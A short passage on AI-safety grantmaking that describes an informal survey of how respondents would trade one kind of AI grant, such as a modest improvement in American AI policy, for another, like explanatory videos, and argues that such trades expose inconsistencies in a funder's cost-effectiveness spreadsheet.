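The fund can also compare unlike grants without microdooms. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how people said they would trade one kind of AI grant for another. One option was to improve American AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the range the respondent thought possible. One person said they would probably take 32.5 explanatory videos instead, because they saw little difference between policies in that part of the range. Such answers are no easier to verify than microdooms, but they show a funder's own inconsistencies. A funder whose spreadsheet makes the policy change worth a thousand videos, but who would still choose 33 videos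 over it, should find out which figure in the spreadsheet they don't believe.
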